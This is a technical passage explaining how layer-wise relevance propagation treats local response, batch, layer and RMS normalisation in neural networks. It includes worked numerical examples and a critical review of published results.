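The recipe divides the zero-order term of the expansion, which is the value at the reference point, equally among the n inputs. Each input also receives its own first-order term. The recipe then divides each input's contribution by the sum of all contributions, so the shares add up to 1 and the rule conserves relevance even where the Taylor expansion is a poor approximation.

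For the normalisation layer, they considered two points. One is the actual input x = (x_1, …, x_n). The other, written here as x⁽ᵏ⁾, is the input at which only neuron k is active:

x⁽ᵏ⁾ = (0, …, 0, x_k, 0, …, 0)

This point is a natural reference because the output there is what neuron k would produce if no neighbour suppressed it. The slope of y_k with respect to a neighbour x_j is

∂y_k/∂x_j = −2bc · x_k x_j / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^(c+1)

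The slope contains the factor x_j, and at x⁽ᵏ⁾ every neighbour is zero, so all these slopes vanish. Expanding there gives

y_k(x) ≈ x_k / (1 + b x_k²)^c

with no terms for the neighbours. If neuron k receives the only term, its share is 100%, which is the identity rule again.

Binder and colleagues therefore took the slopes at the actual input. They used them to estimate the output at x⁽ᵏ⁾, where every neighbour has changed from x_j to 0:

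y_k(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ≈ y_k(x) + Σ_{j≠k} (∂y_k/∂x_j at x) · (0 − x_j)

Solving for y_k(x) and inserting the slopes gives the Taylor rule for this layer:

y_k(x) ≈ x_k / (1 + b x_k²)^c − 2bc Σ_{j≠k} x_k x_j² / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^(c+1)

Neuron k receives the term before the minus sign, which is its output without any neighbours. Each neighbour j receives its own term from the sum, with the minus sign. Neuron k has no slope term because its activation is the same at both points.

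This allocation differs from the general recipe, which would divide the zero-order term equally. In the example with x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 1, an equal split would give the neighbour a positive 43% of the relevance, although the neighbour only reduces y_1. Even a neighbour with zero activation would receive a share. Giving the whole zero-order term to neuron k avoids both problems, but this choice is specific to this layer and does not follow from the expansion.

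The Taylor rule becomes the identity rule as b or c approaches zero, because the layer itself then stops changing the activations.

### A worked example

For x_1 = 2, x_2 = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 1, the relevance of y_1 is divided as follows:

1. Without the neighbour, the denominator would be 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, so neuron 1's term is 2/1.4 = 1.429.
2. With the neighbour, the denominator is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, and the neighbour's term is −2 × 0.1 × 2 × 1/1.5² = −0.178.
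3. The terms add up to 1.251, while the true output is 2/1.5 = 1.333.
4. Dividing by 1.251 gives shares of 114% for neuron 1 and −14% for its neighbour.

A relevance of 10 on y_1 would become 11.4 on neuron 1 and −1.4 on the neighbour.

In a real layer, every neuron is also a neighbour of others. Neuron 2 also has an output, y_2 = 1/1.5 = 0.667, which neuron 1 suppresses. Because neuron 1 is the stronger of the two, the shares for y_2 are more extreme, at 164% for neuron 2 and −64% for neuron 1. The table shows the total each neuron receives from both outputs.

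| Relevance of (y_1, y_2) | Rule | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | Identity | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (4, 2) | Taylor | 3.28 | 2.72 | 6 |
| (4, −2) | Identity | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| (4, −2) | Taylor | 5.85 | −3.85 | 2 |

When both outputs support the class, the Taylor rule moves relevance from the stronger neuron to the weaker one, because the stronger neuron suppresses useful evidence. If y_2 is evidence against the class, neuron 1 gains relevance because it suppresses y_2.

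AlexNet normalises each filter's output using neighbouring filters at the same image position, so the two rules assign the same total relevance to each position and differ only in how they divide it among the filters. This difference affects the heatmap when the convolution below passes each filter's relevance to the pixels. Filters in AlexNet's first layer cover 11 × 11 pixels, so the normalisation layer above them can move relevance only within patches of that size. The second normalisation layer can move it further because its inputs depend on larger parts of the image.

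### Why the shares stay bounded

The Taylor rule for normalisation has both positive and negative terms, but they can never come close to cancelling. It therefore avoids a problem with the basic rule for weighted sums, which divides by a sum of positive and negative terms and can produce very large shares when they nearly cancel.

To see this, compare the neighbours' part of the sum in the denominator with the rest:

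t = b Σ_{j≠k} x_j² / (1 + b x_k²)

The size of the neighbours' terms together, divided by neuron k's term, is then

r = 2ct / (1 + t)^(c+1)

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero shows that r is largest at t = 1/c, where it equals

2 / (1 + 1/c)^(c+1)

This is 45% for c = 0.75, the exponent in AlexNet, and 50% for c = 1. It stays below 2/e, or 74%, however large c is. The sum of all the terms therefore always has the same sign as x_k, and the shares are bounded. At c = 0.75, neuron k receives at most 183% of the relevance, and its neighbours together receive at least −83%.

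Because the denominator stays away from zero, the shares also change smoothly with the activations, so a jump in the heatmap must come from another layer. The identity rule is continuous too, so continuity is not a reason to prefer either rule.

How much the two rules differ in practice depends on the size of the activations. AlexNet uses b = 0.0001, a constant of 2 in place of the 1, and four neighbours for most neurons. If all five activations are 10, the neighbours together receive −3% of the relevance, so the Taylor rule barely differs from the identity rule. If all five are 100, t equals 4/3, which is 1/c, and the shares reach their extremes of 183% for the neuron itself and −83% for its neighbours together.

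Shares of that size are bounded but substantial. For each unit of relevance on an output, the absolute values of the positive and negative shares add up to as much as 2.66. In the worst case, two such layers could multiply the absolute relevance by about 7, although the net relevance would stay the same and much of the increase would probably cancel in the layers below.

### Strong neighbours receive too little

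The bound also has a drawback. Once t exceeds 1/c, r falls again, so a neighbour that suppresses the output almost completely receives less negative relevance than one that suppresses it moderately. In the table, only the neighbour varies, with x_1 = 2, b = 0.1 and c = 1 held fixed.

| Neighbour x_2 | Output y_1 | Output lost to the neighbour | Share of neuron 1 | Share of neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
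| 0 | 1.43 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 7% | 114% | −14% |
| 2 | 1.11 | 22% | 153% | −53% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 53% | 199% | −99% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 88% | 127% | −27% |

At x_2 = 10, the neighbour reduces the output by 88% but receives a smaller negative share than at x_2 = 2, where it reduces the output by 22%. This happens because the Taylor rule measures the neighbour's influence by the slope of the output curve at the current value of x_2. When the output is already close to zero, the curve is nearly flat, so a small further increase in x_2 hardly lowers the output.

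Binder and colleagues describe the relevance of a suppressing neuron as proportional to the square of its activation. This is correct across neighbours of the same neuron in the same image, because they share a denominator. A neighbour with activation 2 receives four times as much negative relevance from y_k as a neighbour with activation 1. The proportionality does not hold when a single neighbour's activation grows, because the denominator grows too.

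For weak neighbours, the rule instead overstates the neighbour's effect. With x_2 = 1, the neighbour lowers the output by 0.095, but its Taylor term is −0.178, nearly twice that size. This is because the neighbour's effect grows with the square of x_2, and for a square, slope times activation is double the actual change.

Binder and colleagues name higher-order expansions as future work. The example shows what a second-order expansion could achieve. At x⁽ᵏ⁾, where the first-order terms vanish, the second-order term for a neighbour is

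−bc · x_k x_j² / (1 + b x_k²)^(c+1)

For x_2 = 1 this is −0.102, much closer to the true effect, and the terms add up to 1.327 instead of 1.251. But the second-order term keeps growing with x_2. When x_2 reaches about 3.74, it cancels neuron 1's term, so the sum is zero and the shares are undefined. The shares become very large as x_2 rises toward this value, and they change sign above it.

One could also skip the expansion and divide the exact loss of output among the neighbours in proportion to their squared activations. The terms would then add up to the true output, but with x_2 = 10, neuron 1 would receive 814% of the relevance and the neighbour −714%. The first-order rule is less accurate than either alternative for weak neighbours, but its shares stay within fixed limits.

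### Results on three datasets

Binder and colleagues compared the identity and Taylor rules by pixel-flipping on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs. They replaced pixels with random colours and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better, averaging the results over 5,000 images per dataset.

They first checked whether the identity rule produces informative heatmaps. On CIFAR-10, the score fell fastest when they replaced the most relevant pixels first, more slowly when they replaced pixels in random order, and slowest when they replaced the least relevant first. Ignoring the normalisation layers therefore still gives a pixel ranking that is better than chance.

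Then they changed the rule for the normalisation layers but kept the rule for the weighted sums. On CIFAR-10, the Taylor rule reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with the ε-rule at ε = 0.01, and from 56.13 to 53.82 with the αβ-rule at β = 1. For ImageNet and MIT Places, they report only the differences. The table shows the change in area when the Taylor rule replaces the identity rule, so negative numbers mean the Taylor rule did better.

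| Rule for weighted sums | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | MIT Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | not reported | −35.84 | −33.13 |
| ε = 0.01 | −1.63 | −26.84 | −24.59 |
| ε = 100 | not reported | +8.47 | +5.34 |
| αβ-rule, β = 1 | −2.31 | +0.29 | −0.39 |
| αβ-rule, β = 0 | not reported | +1.98 | −1.06 |

With ε at 1 or 0.01, the Taylor rule did better than ignoring the normalisation in every comparison. These settings also gave the best heatmaps overall under the Taylor rule. At ε = 100, the Taylor rule did worse on both large datasets, and with the αβ-rule it made little difference on those datasets.

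Binder and colleagues suggest that smoothing explains the pattern. A large ε suppresses small contributions, and the αβ-rule produces smooth heatmaps at both values of β, so the finer distinctions the Taylor rule makes may have little effect. This explanation fits the results on the large datasets but not the result for β = 1 on CIFAR-10, where the relative gain was about 4%, as with the ε-rule.

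The paper may have swapped the figures for ε = 1 and ε = 0.01. In another of its comparisons, which varies ε under a fixed normalisation rule, raising ε from 0.01 to 1 on ImageNet lowered the area by 21.29 under the identity rule but only by 12.29 under the Taylor rule. The Taylor rule's advantage should therefore be 9 points smaller at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.01, but in the table it is 9 points larger. MIT Places shows the same contradiction, with a difference of 8.54 points. Swapping the two rows would resolve both contradictions, and the advantage is large at either setting.

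The rule for the weighted sums often matters more than the rule for normalisation. On CIFAR-10, changing from the αβ-rule to the ε-rule lowered the area by about 19 points, roughly ten times the gain from the Taylor rule. On the two larger datasets, changing β from 1 to 0 raised the area by 49 to 51 points, whichever normalisation rule was used.

### How far the results support better selectivity

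The comparison used the same network and changed only the normalisation rule, so it is better evidence than most comparisons of pooling rules. Negative relevance plausibly explains the gain, because it moves pixels that drive neurons that hold the score down towards the end of the ranking. Removing those pixels early would delay the fall in the score, and a ranking does better in pixel-flipping when the score falls sooner.

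The missing error bars matter most for the small differences. Changes with the αβ-rule lie between −1.06 and +1.98 and have different signs on different datasets, so nobody can distinguish them from zero without a measure of spread. Changes of 25 to 36 points that recur on two datasets are unlikely to be chance. But the paper gives no absolute areas for these datasets, so readers cannot tell how large a fraction of the total 30 points is.

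Random noise is a more serious concern. The method comes from Samek and colleagues, who replaced regions of 9 × 9 pixels with values from a uniform distribution. They reasoned that a region is relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Binder and colleagues report no repetitions, although averaging over 5,000 images should remove most of the randomness.

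Averaging does not make noisy images look any more like the training data. Noise may be a particular problem in networks with local response normalisation, because random pixels contain many sharp edges and filters in the lower layers tend to respond strongly to edges. Their responses enlarge the denominators and suppress other filters at the same positions. The score can then fall because of the inserted noise as well as the missing evidence, and this effect passes through the normalisation layer whose rule is being tested.

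Both rankings are tested with the same kind of replacement, so noise does not necessarily favour the Taylor rule. But rankings of explanation methods can change with the replacement, as Picard and colleagues showed for deletion tests on a ResNet-50, and Binder and colleagues used only random colours. Repeating the test with blurred or inpainted pixels would show whether the gain comes from the rule or the test.

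Their conclusion that the extension can "clearly outperform the original LRP method" is therefore too general. It holds for the ε-rule with a small or moderate ε, under one kind of replacement. The more cautious claim in the 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues fits the results better. The tutorial also recommends the z⁺ rule (β = 0) as the default for hidden layers. With that rule, the Taylor rule made the area slightly worse on ImageNet and slightly better on MIT Places, so users who follow this default have no clear reason to prefer the Taylor rule to the identity rule.

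The simpler rule remained in use after the Taylor rule was introduced. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied LRP with the z⁺ rule to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogleNet and bypassed all normalisation layers (VGG-16 has none). In 2020, *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* still said it was unclear how LRP should treat normalisation layers. By then, most new image networks used batch normalisation instead of local response normalisation.

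## Batch normalisation: folding it into the weights

Batch normalisation is easier to handle than local response normalisation because a trained network applies it in the same way to every image. During training, the layer normalises each channel, meaning the output of one convolutional filter at all positions, with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of images. After training, it uses stored values instead:

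y = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Here z is the value entering the layer, μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. In practice σ includes a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since μ, σ, γ and β are fixed for each channel, the layer only multiplies z by γ/σ and adds the constant β − γμ/σ.

### The folding formulas

A weighted sum followed by a fixed scaling and shift is just another weighted sum. Folding replaces the two layers with one. If batch normalisation comes directly after a linear or convolutional layer with weights w_jk and biases b_k, the merged layer has

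w′_jk = γ_k w_jk / σ_k

b′_k = γ_k (b_k − μ_k) / σ_k + β_k

If it comes directly before the linear layer, the merged layer has

w′_jk = γ_j w_jk / σ_j

b′_k = b_k + Σ_j w_jk (β_j − γ_j μ_j / σ_j)

Folding batch normalisation into the weights leaves the network's predictions the same apart from rounding errors. LRP then treats the merged layer like any other weighted sum and needs no rule for batch normalisation.

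### Where folding needs care

A ReLU between the two layers prevents a direct merger. This happens in DenseNets, image networks in which each block passes its activations to all later blocks. Every block starts with batch normalisation, then a ReLU, then a convolution. Folding backwards is impractical because one earlier convolution feeds many blocks, each with its own normalisation. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, solve this by swapping the normalisation and the ReLU. They define the threshold

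t = μ − βσ/γ

which is the value of z that gives y = 0. A modified ReLU passes z on unchanged if y would be positive, and outputs t otherwise. Batch normalisation then turns t into zero, so the result is the same as before, and the normalisation now sits next to the convolution and can be folded into it.

If γ is positive, y is positive when z > t, and if γ is negative, y is positive when z < t. The paper gives the second condition as z < −t, which is wrong unless t is zero. For example, with μ = 4, σ = 1, γ = −1 and β = 0, t is 4 and an input of 2 should give an output of 2, but the printed condition gives 0.

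The swap also means that LRP's basic rule can send relevance to an inactive neuron, because the neuron now outputs t instead of zero. With μ = 2, σ = 2, γ = 1, β = 0 and a weight of 1 in the next layer, the neuron contributes 1. The new bias of −1 cancels this contribution, so the prediction does not change.

Zero padding causes a different problem. Many convolutions surround the image with zeros so that the filters can cover its border. If batch normalisation comes before the convolution, its shift applies to the image but not to the zeros. In an example from Pahde and colleagues, the normalisation adds 1 to every value of a 3 × 3 input, and a 2 × 2 filter sums the values it covers. The shift then adds 4 to outputs in the middle, 2 along the edges and 1 at the corners. The merged layer therefore needs a separate bias for each position, but an ordinary convolution has only one per channel.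 *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* describes writing the convolution as one large weight matrix with a bias for every output neuron, though it does so for other kinds of normalisation and does not test the method.

A residual network, or ResNet, uses skip connections to add each block's input to that block's output. The normalisation layers inside the block usually follow convolutions and fold into them easily, but LRP needs a separate rule to divide relevance between the two branches of the addition. Networks that join several inputs need batch normalisation folded into only some of a layer's weights. For example, the Relation Network, which answers questions about pictures, combines image features with coordinates and an encoded question. Only 48 of the 180 values entering its first fully connected layer have passed through batch normalisation,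 so folding must change only the weights for those 48.

### One neuron, three treatments

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron, so that z = 4, and the batch normalisation layer has μ = 2, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0. The output is (4 − 2)/2 = 1. If the relevance is also 1, the basic rule gives these results:

| Treatment of batch normalisation | Input 1 | Input 2 | Absorbed by the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
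| Ignored (identity rule) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Separate layer | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Folded | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

As a separate layer, the normalisation turns a relevance of 1 into 2, because z contributes 4/2 = 2 to an output of 1. The linear layer below then divides the 2 in the ratio 3 to 1, giving 1.5 and 0.5. Folding produces the same two values in one step, as contributions alongside a bias of −1. The ε-rule with a negligible ε gives the same numbers.

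Each folded value equals the amount by which the output falls if one sets that input to zero. But the values add up to 2, while the neuron's relevance is 1. Ignoring the layer conserves relevance but understates the effect of both inputs.

Under the z⁺ rule, folding makes no difference in this example. The rule leaves out the negative bias and divides the relevance into 0.75 and 0.25, as it would without the normalisation. More generally, when batch normalisation directly follows a linear layer and γ is positive, the factor γ/σ cancels out of the shares. Folding can then affect a z⁺ heatmap only through the biases, which some implementations count as extra inputs.

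### A negative scale reverses the evidence

The learned scale γ can be negative, and then ignoring the layer gives credit to the wrong inputs. Take contributions of 3 and −1, with μ = 4, σ = 1, γ = −1 and β = 0. The sum is 2 and the output is −(2 − 4) = 2. For a relevance of 2, the z⁺ rule gives:

| Treatment of batch normalisation | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 2 | 0 |
| Separate layer | 0 | 0 |
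| Folded | 0 | 2 |

Folding changes the contributions to −3 and 1 and adds a bias of 4, so the z⁺ rule passes relevance only to the second input. If the normalisation is kept as a separate layer, its single input contributes −2, so the z⁺ rule passes no relevance back through it.

Setting the first input to zero raises the output from 2 to 5, and setting the second to zero lowers it from 2 to 1. The first input therefore lowers the output and the second raises it, so the folded form gives the correct signs. The basic rule also gets the signs wrong when it ignores the layer, giving 3 and −1 instead of −3 and 1.

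Even the folded z⁺ result exaggerates the second input's relevance, because that input contributes only 1 while the bias contributes 4. If we treat the bias as an extra input, it absorbs 1.6 of the relevance and the second input receives 0.4.

### The same function, different heatmaps

These examples violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Sarpong and Commey list it among the axioms by which researchers compare attribution methods. Gradient × input satisfies it because derivatives depend only on the function. The basic rule also gives the same result whether batch normalisation is folded in or kept as a separate layer, because the intermediate value z cancels. The discrepancies come from the identity rule and from rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently.

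Folding removes the differences that batch normalisation causes, but it does not make LRP implementation-invariant. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) show this in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* with a network that takes a grid of four images as input. A separate classifier handles each image, so the other three images cannot affect that classifier's score. They then insert a linear layer with two extra neurons. One neuron sums the activations from the three unconnected images, the other computes the negative of that sum, and the two cancel in the next layer.

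Suppose the connected image contributes 2 to a neuron in that layer, and the unconnected images contribute 50, which is cancelled by a contribution of −50 from the same activations. The total is 2. The z⁺ rule ignores the −50 and sends 50/52, or 96%, of the relevance to images that have no influence on the score. The basic rule sends both the 50 and the −50 back to the same activations, where they cancel.

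Rao and colleagues built this network to expose the problem, and nobody would train one like it. But it shows that merging the normalisation layers selects one version of a network by convention, and that other rearrangements can still change the heatmap. Pahde and colleagues call the version without the problematic layers the canonical form.

### Why choose the folded version

The folded form gives each input's effect the correct sign, even when γ is negative. It also avoids dividing by z, which the basic rule does if the normalisation is ignored, and which can be close to zero even when the neuron's output is not. Suppose the contributions are 3 and −2.9, with μ = −2, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0. Then z is 0.1 and the output is 1.05. If the relevance is also 1.05, ignoring the normalisation gives the inputs 31.5 and −30.45, whereas folding gives them 1.5 and −1.45 and assigns the remaining 1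 to the bias.

In the folded form, the denominator is the output. It can also approach zero, but in a ReLU network the neuron's relevance usually shrinks with it. In exact arithmetic, treating batch normalisation as a separate layer gives the same result as folding, but it includes a division by z, which fails if z is exactly zero.

One could also design a new LRP rule for the batch normalisation layer. The longer version of *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* describes an earlier attempt that compared several LRP rules on MobileNet, ResNet and DenseNet and proposed one intended to work across architectures. Several obvious rules had performed poorly on such networks. A special rule leaves the network's structure unchanged, which helps where folding is awkward, but it adds another choice that can change the heatmap.

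### Folding compared by eye

*Breaking Batch Normalization* tested folding against the identity rule, with the z⁺ rule in the hidden layers. The image networks were a small convolutional network for MNIST (99.24% accuracy), one with seven convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 (93.78%), and a pre-trained VGG-16 with batch normalisation for ImageNet. The researchers compared the heatmaps by eye, looking for contrast between object and background.

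On MNIST, folding and the identity rule gave results that looked almost the same, except that folding put less relevance inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9. On CIFAR-10, the difference was clearest for images with uneven backgrounds, including a frog, a horse and a deer, where the identity rule did poorly. On ImageNet, folding removed most of the relevance from the background.

Folding did not help the fully connected networks for MNIST. Two networks with batch normalisation reached 97.42% and 98.31% accuracy, but their heatmaps highlighted the whole centre of the image both with and without folding. A network without batch normalisation had similar accuracy (97.81%) and gave a useful heatmap.

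The standard of comparison is weak because it is based on the assumption that a good heatmap marks what a person would mark. If a network recognises ships by the water around them, a faithful heatmap should highlight the water. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, batch normalisation directly follows each convolution, so a positive γ cancels under the z⁺ rule. The improvement must come from channels with a negative γ or from the biases, which the researchers counted as extra inputs. They did not test the two separately.

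### Measurements on seven image networks

Pahde and colleagues replaced visual judgement with several numerical tests. They explained up to 640 images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Each cell in the table gives the value before and after folding, for LRP with the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers and the ε-rule in the fully connected ones. Selectivity here is the average fall in the class score as they blurred the image, starting with the most relevant regions. Localisation is the share of relevance inside a box around the object, and sensitivity measures how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly.

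| Network | Selectivity (higher is better) | Localisation (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.18 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
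| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.62 → 0.18 |

Localisation improved in all seven networks. Selectivity rose clearly in the DenseNets and EfficientNet-B4 but stayed the same in both ResNets. Heatmaps became much more stable in the DenseNets and slightly to moderately less stable in the other networks. The tables include no measure of spread, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

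Folding can also make heatmaps worse. With the αβ-rule at β = 1 in the convolutional layers, folding reduced selectivity on EfficientNet-B0 from 0.29 to 0.20 and localisation from 0.79 to 0.73. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this rule does not suit EfficientNets. But before folding, the rule had the highest selectivity of the three methods they tried on that network, so the problem is combining the rule with folding.

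They also tested a Relation Network on artificial scenes where the objects needed to answer each question are known. For complex questions, the share of the most relevant pixels that fell on those objects rose from 0.54 to 0.63 under LRP. For simple questions, it stayed at 0.70. Selectivity hardly changed in either case.

The baseline for folding is less clear than in the visual study. Pahde and colleagues list LRP rules for convolutional and fully connected layers but none for the batch normalisation layers left in the original networks. If the software used the ordinary gradient for those layers, for example, it would have multiplied the relevance by γ/σ. We therefore cannot tell from the results how much better folding is than the identity rule.

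Folding may also change the best settings for the other layers. The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of settings on a VGG-13 network, each with and without folding. The settings controlled how much extra weight positive contributions received in different parts of the network. For selectivity, the best setting in the lowest layers depended strongly on whether the network was folded, so comparing folded and unfolded networks with settings fixed in advance can favour one of them.

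### Residual networks

Recent work on residual networks has concentrated on the skip connections. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) passes relevance through batch normalisation unchanged and uses the z⁺ rule for the linear layers. Where a skip connection joins the main branch, the method divides relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two inputs. If the main branch supplies 3 and the skip connection −1, they receive 75% and 25% of the relevance. This conserves relevance and prevents opposite signs from cancelling in the denominator, but it gives the skip connection positive relevance even though its value lowered the sum.

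On ImageNet and a set of bird photographs, their method outperformed the others they tried in insertion and deletion tests on a ResNet-50. This does not show that ignoring batch normalisation is generally safe, because under the z⁺ rule, ignoring it gives the same result as folding it for every channel with a positive γ, apart from the biases. The method also reduces the finished heatmap to eight levels of relevance, which affects the scores.

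Folding matters more for the method in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025), which the paper applies to image networks including ResNet-50. To avoid small denominators, the method multiplies each contribution by the relevance of the neuron above and divides by the number of inputs instead of the sum of the contributions. Relevance is then conserved only up to a constant factor. Without division by the sum, γ/σ no longer cancels, so leaving it out would change the relative importance of the channels even if every γ were positive.

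### Who receives the bias?

Folding determines which weights to use, but not what to do with the relevance that the new bias absorbs. Rao and colleagues found some evidence that these biases carry much of the information about a class. Blurring gradient × input heatmaps made object localisation much better in a VGG19 without batch normalisation, but did not systematically improve it in a VGG19 with batch normalisation. They suggest that centring the activations around zero makes the signs of individual contributions nearly random, so the biases determine whether a feature counts for or against the class.

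In the first example, the folded contributions are 1.5 and 0.5, and the bias is −1. Dividing the bias equally between the inputs gives relevances of 1 and 0. Dividing it in proportion to their contributions gives 0.75 and 0.25, the same as ignoring the layer. Both choices conserve relevance, and the folded network gives no reason to prefer either.

Another option is to subtract from each contribution its average over the training images. The layer stores only the average of the summed contributions, μ = 2. If each input contributes 1 on average, the deviations are 2 and 0, and dividing by σ gives relevances of 1 and 0. If the averages are 2 and 0 instead, the relevances are 0.5 and 0.5. Measuring the separate averages would require running the network on training images.

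## Layer normalisation and RMS normalisation: why the denominator is held constant

A transformer represents each token, such as a word, part of a word or patch of an image, by a vector of numbers. Layer normalisation rescales one such vector at a time. For a vector with N activations x_1, …, x_N, it computes

y_i = γ_i (x_i − μ) / √(ε + σ²) + β_i

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the N activations, γ_i and β_i are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. RMS normalisation, named after the root mean square, does not subtract the mean and usually has no shift:

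y_i = γ_i x_i / √(ε + q), where q = Σ_j x_j² / N

BERT and GPT-2 use layer normalisation, and the Llama models use RMS normalisation.

Layer normalisation and RMS normalisation cannot be folded like batch normalisation, because they compute μ, σ² or q anew from each vector that LRP has to explain. Every activation therefore influences the denominator of all N outputs, so no fixed set of weights reproduces the layer. Only γ and β are constants that can merge with the next linear layer.

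In these examples, γ is 1, β is 0 and ε is neglected. The input (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so layer normalisation turns it into (1, −1). The input (6, 2) gives the same output.

### How the relevance disappears

Ali and colleagues worked out what gradient × input does to the total relevance in layer normalisation. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Subtracting the mean gives z_i = x_i − μ. This is a weighted sum without a bias, so the total relevance stays the same.
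2. Dividing by s = √(ε + σ²) gives y_i = z_i/s. Raising z_i increases y_i directly but also changes s, which affects every output. The slopes are ∂y_j/∂z_i = δ_ij/s − z_i z_j/(N s³), where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.
3. With these slopes, the layer-by-layer form of gradient × input becomes R(z_i) = R(y_i) − z_i²/(N s²) · Σ_j R(y_j).
4. The squares z_i² add up to Nσ², so summing over i gives

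Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − σ²/(ε + σ²)) Σ_i R(y_i)

The factor in brackets equals ε/(ε + σ²). With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a variance of 1, it is about 0.00001, so a total relevance of 10 at the output becomes 0.0001 at the input.

RMS normalisation divides without first subtracting the mean. The same calculation applies with x_i in place of z_i and q in place of σ², which gives a factor of ε/(ε + q).

The collapse follows from scale invariance. The sum Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which the score changes when all activations in the vector grow by the same percentage. Apart from the effect of ε, normalisation cancels such growth, so the inputs (3, 1) and (6, 2) give the same output and the rate is zero whatever the layers above compute.

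The total relevance falls to zero, but the individual values can still be nonzero. Suppose RMS normalisation receives (3, 4) and the two outputs have relevances of 1 and 0. The squared inputs are 9 and 16, which sum to 25, so the formula in step 3 gives 1 − 9/25 = 0.64 for the first neuron and 0 − 16/25 = −0.64 for the second. A heatmap of such values still has a brightest point and may look normal.

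Skip connections can make a non-zero total relevance reappear closer to the input. Many transformer blocks compute x + F(norm(x)), where F is a small network, and the model normalises the result again before computing the score. This last normalisation makes the total relevance at the block's output zero. Suppose F receives 3 of that relevance and the skip connection receives −3. The normalisation inside the block reduces the 3 to zero, but the −3 passes through the skip connection unchanged. The total relevance at the block's input is then −3, regardless of the score.

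### Why a Taylor rule worked for local response normalisation

Derivatives caused less trouble in the older networks with local response normalisation, partly because of the constant in the normalisation's denominator. AlexNet adds 2 to a small multiple of the squared activations, while a transformer adds only ε. If a neuron and its four neighbours all have activations of 10, gradient × input keeps 96% of the relevance in AlexNet's layer. The layer approaches scale invariance only for much larger activations.

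The Taylor rule of Binder and colleagues also differs from gradient × input, because its terms can never nearly cancel. It would work even in RMS normalisation, which has the form of Binder's layer with an exponent of ½ and ε in place of the constant. By the bound derived earlier, a neuron would receive at most 163% of its output's relevance. In a vector of 768 equal activations, the size BERT's smaller version uses, it would receive about 104% and its 767 neighbours together would receive −4%, so the rule would hardly differ from the identity rule.

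Dividing the terms of gradient × input by their sum does not solve the problem. For the input (3, 4) and ε = 10⁻⁵, the terms for the first output are 0.64 and −0.64, and their sum is about 0.0000008, so the shares would be roughly 800,000 and −800,000.

### Holding the denominator constant

Ali and colleagues avoid the collapse by treating the denominator as a constant. For RMS normalisation, this gives exactly the identity rule, as it does for local response normalisation.

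In layer normalisation the mean subtraction remains. Ali and colleagues treat it as a linear layer and obtain

R(x_i) = Σ_j x_i (δ_ij − 1/N) / (x_j − μ) · R(y_j)

(The paper calls N the number of tokens, but in a standard transformer it is the number of activations in one token's vector.) The detached denominator appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each share, so it cancels.

The table compares four treatments for the input (3, 1) when the outputs have relevances of 1 and 0.

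| Treatment | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denominator constant (Ali and colleagues) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Mean and denominator constant | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Identity rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the mean is also held constant, it becomes a bias of −2. Neuron 1 then contributes 3 to an output of 1, so its relevance triples, as can also happen in batch normalisation.

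The negative relevance under the rule of Ali and colleagues makes sense, because raising the second activation raises the mean, which lowers the first output. The identity rule does not show this effect. But under the rule of Ali and colleagues, the size of the relevances depends on an offset that the layer removes. Adding 100 to both activations gives (103, 101) and leaves the output unchanged, yet the relevances become 51.5 and −50.5, while the identity rule still gives 1 and 0.

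This problem disappears when the mean is close to zero. With a mean of exactly zero and 768 activations, the rule leaves 99.9% of an output's relevance with the corresponding input. The choice between the two rules therefore matters mainly when the mean of a model's vectors is large compared with their spread.

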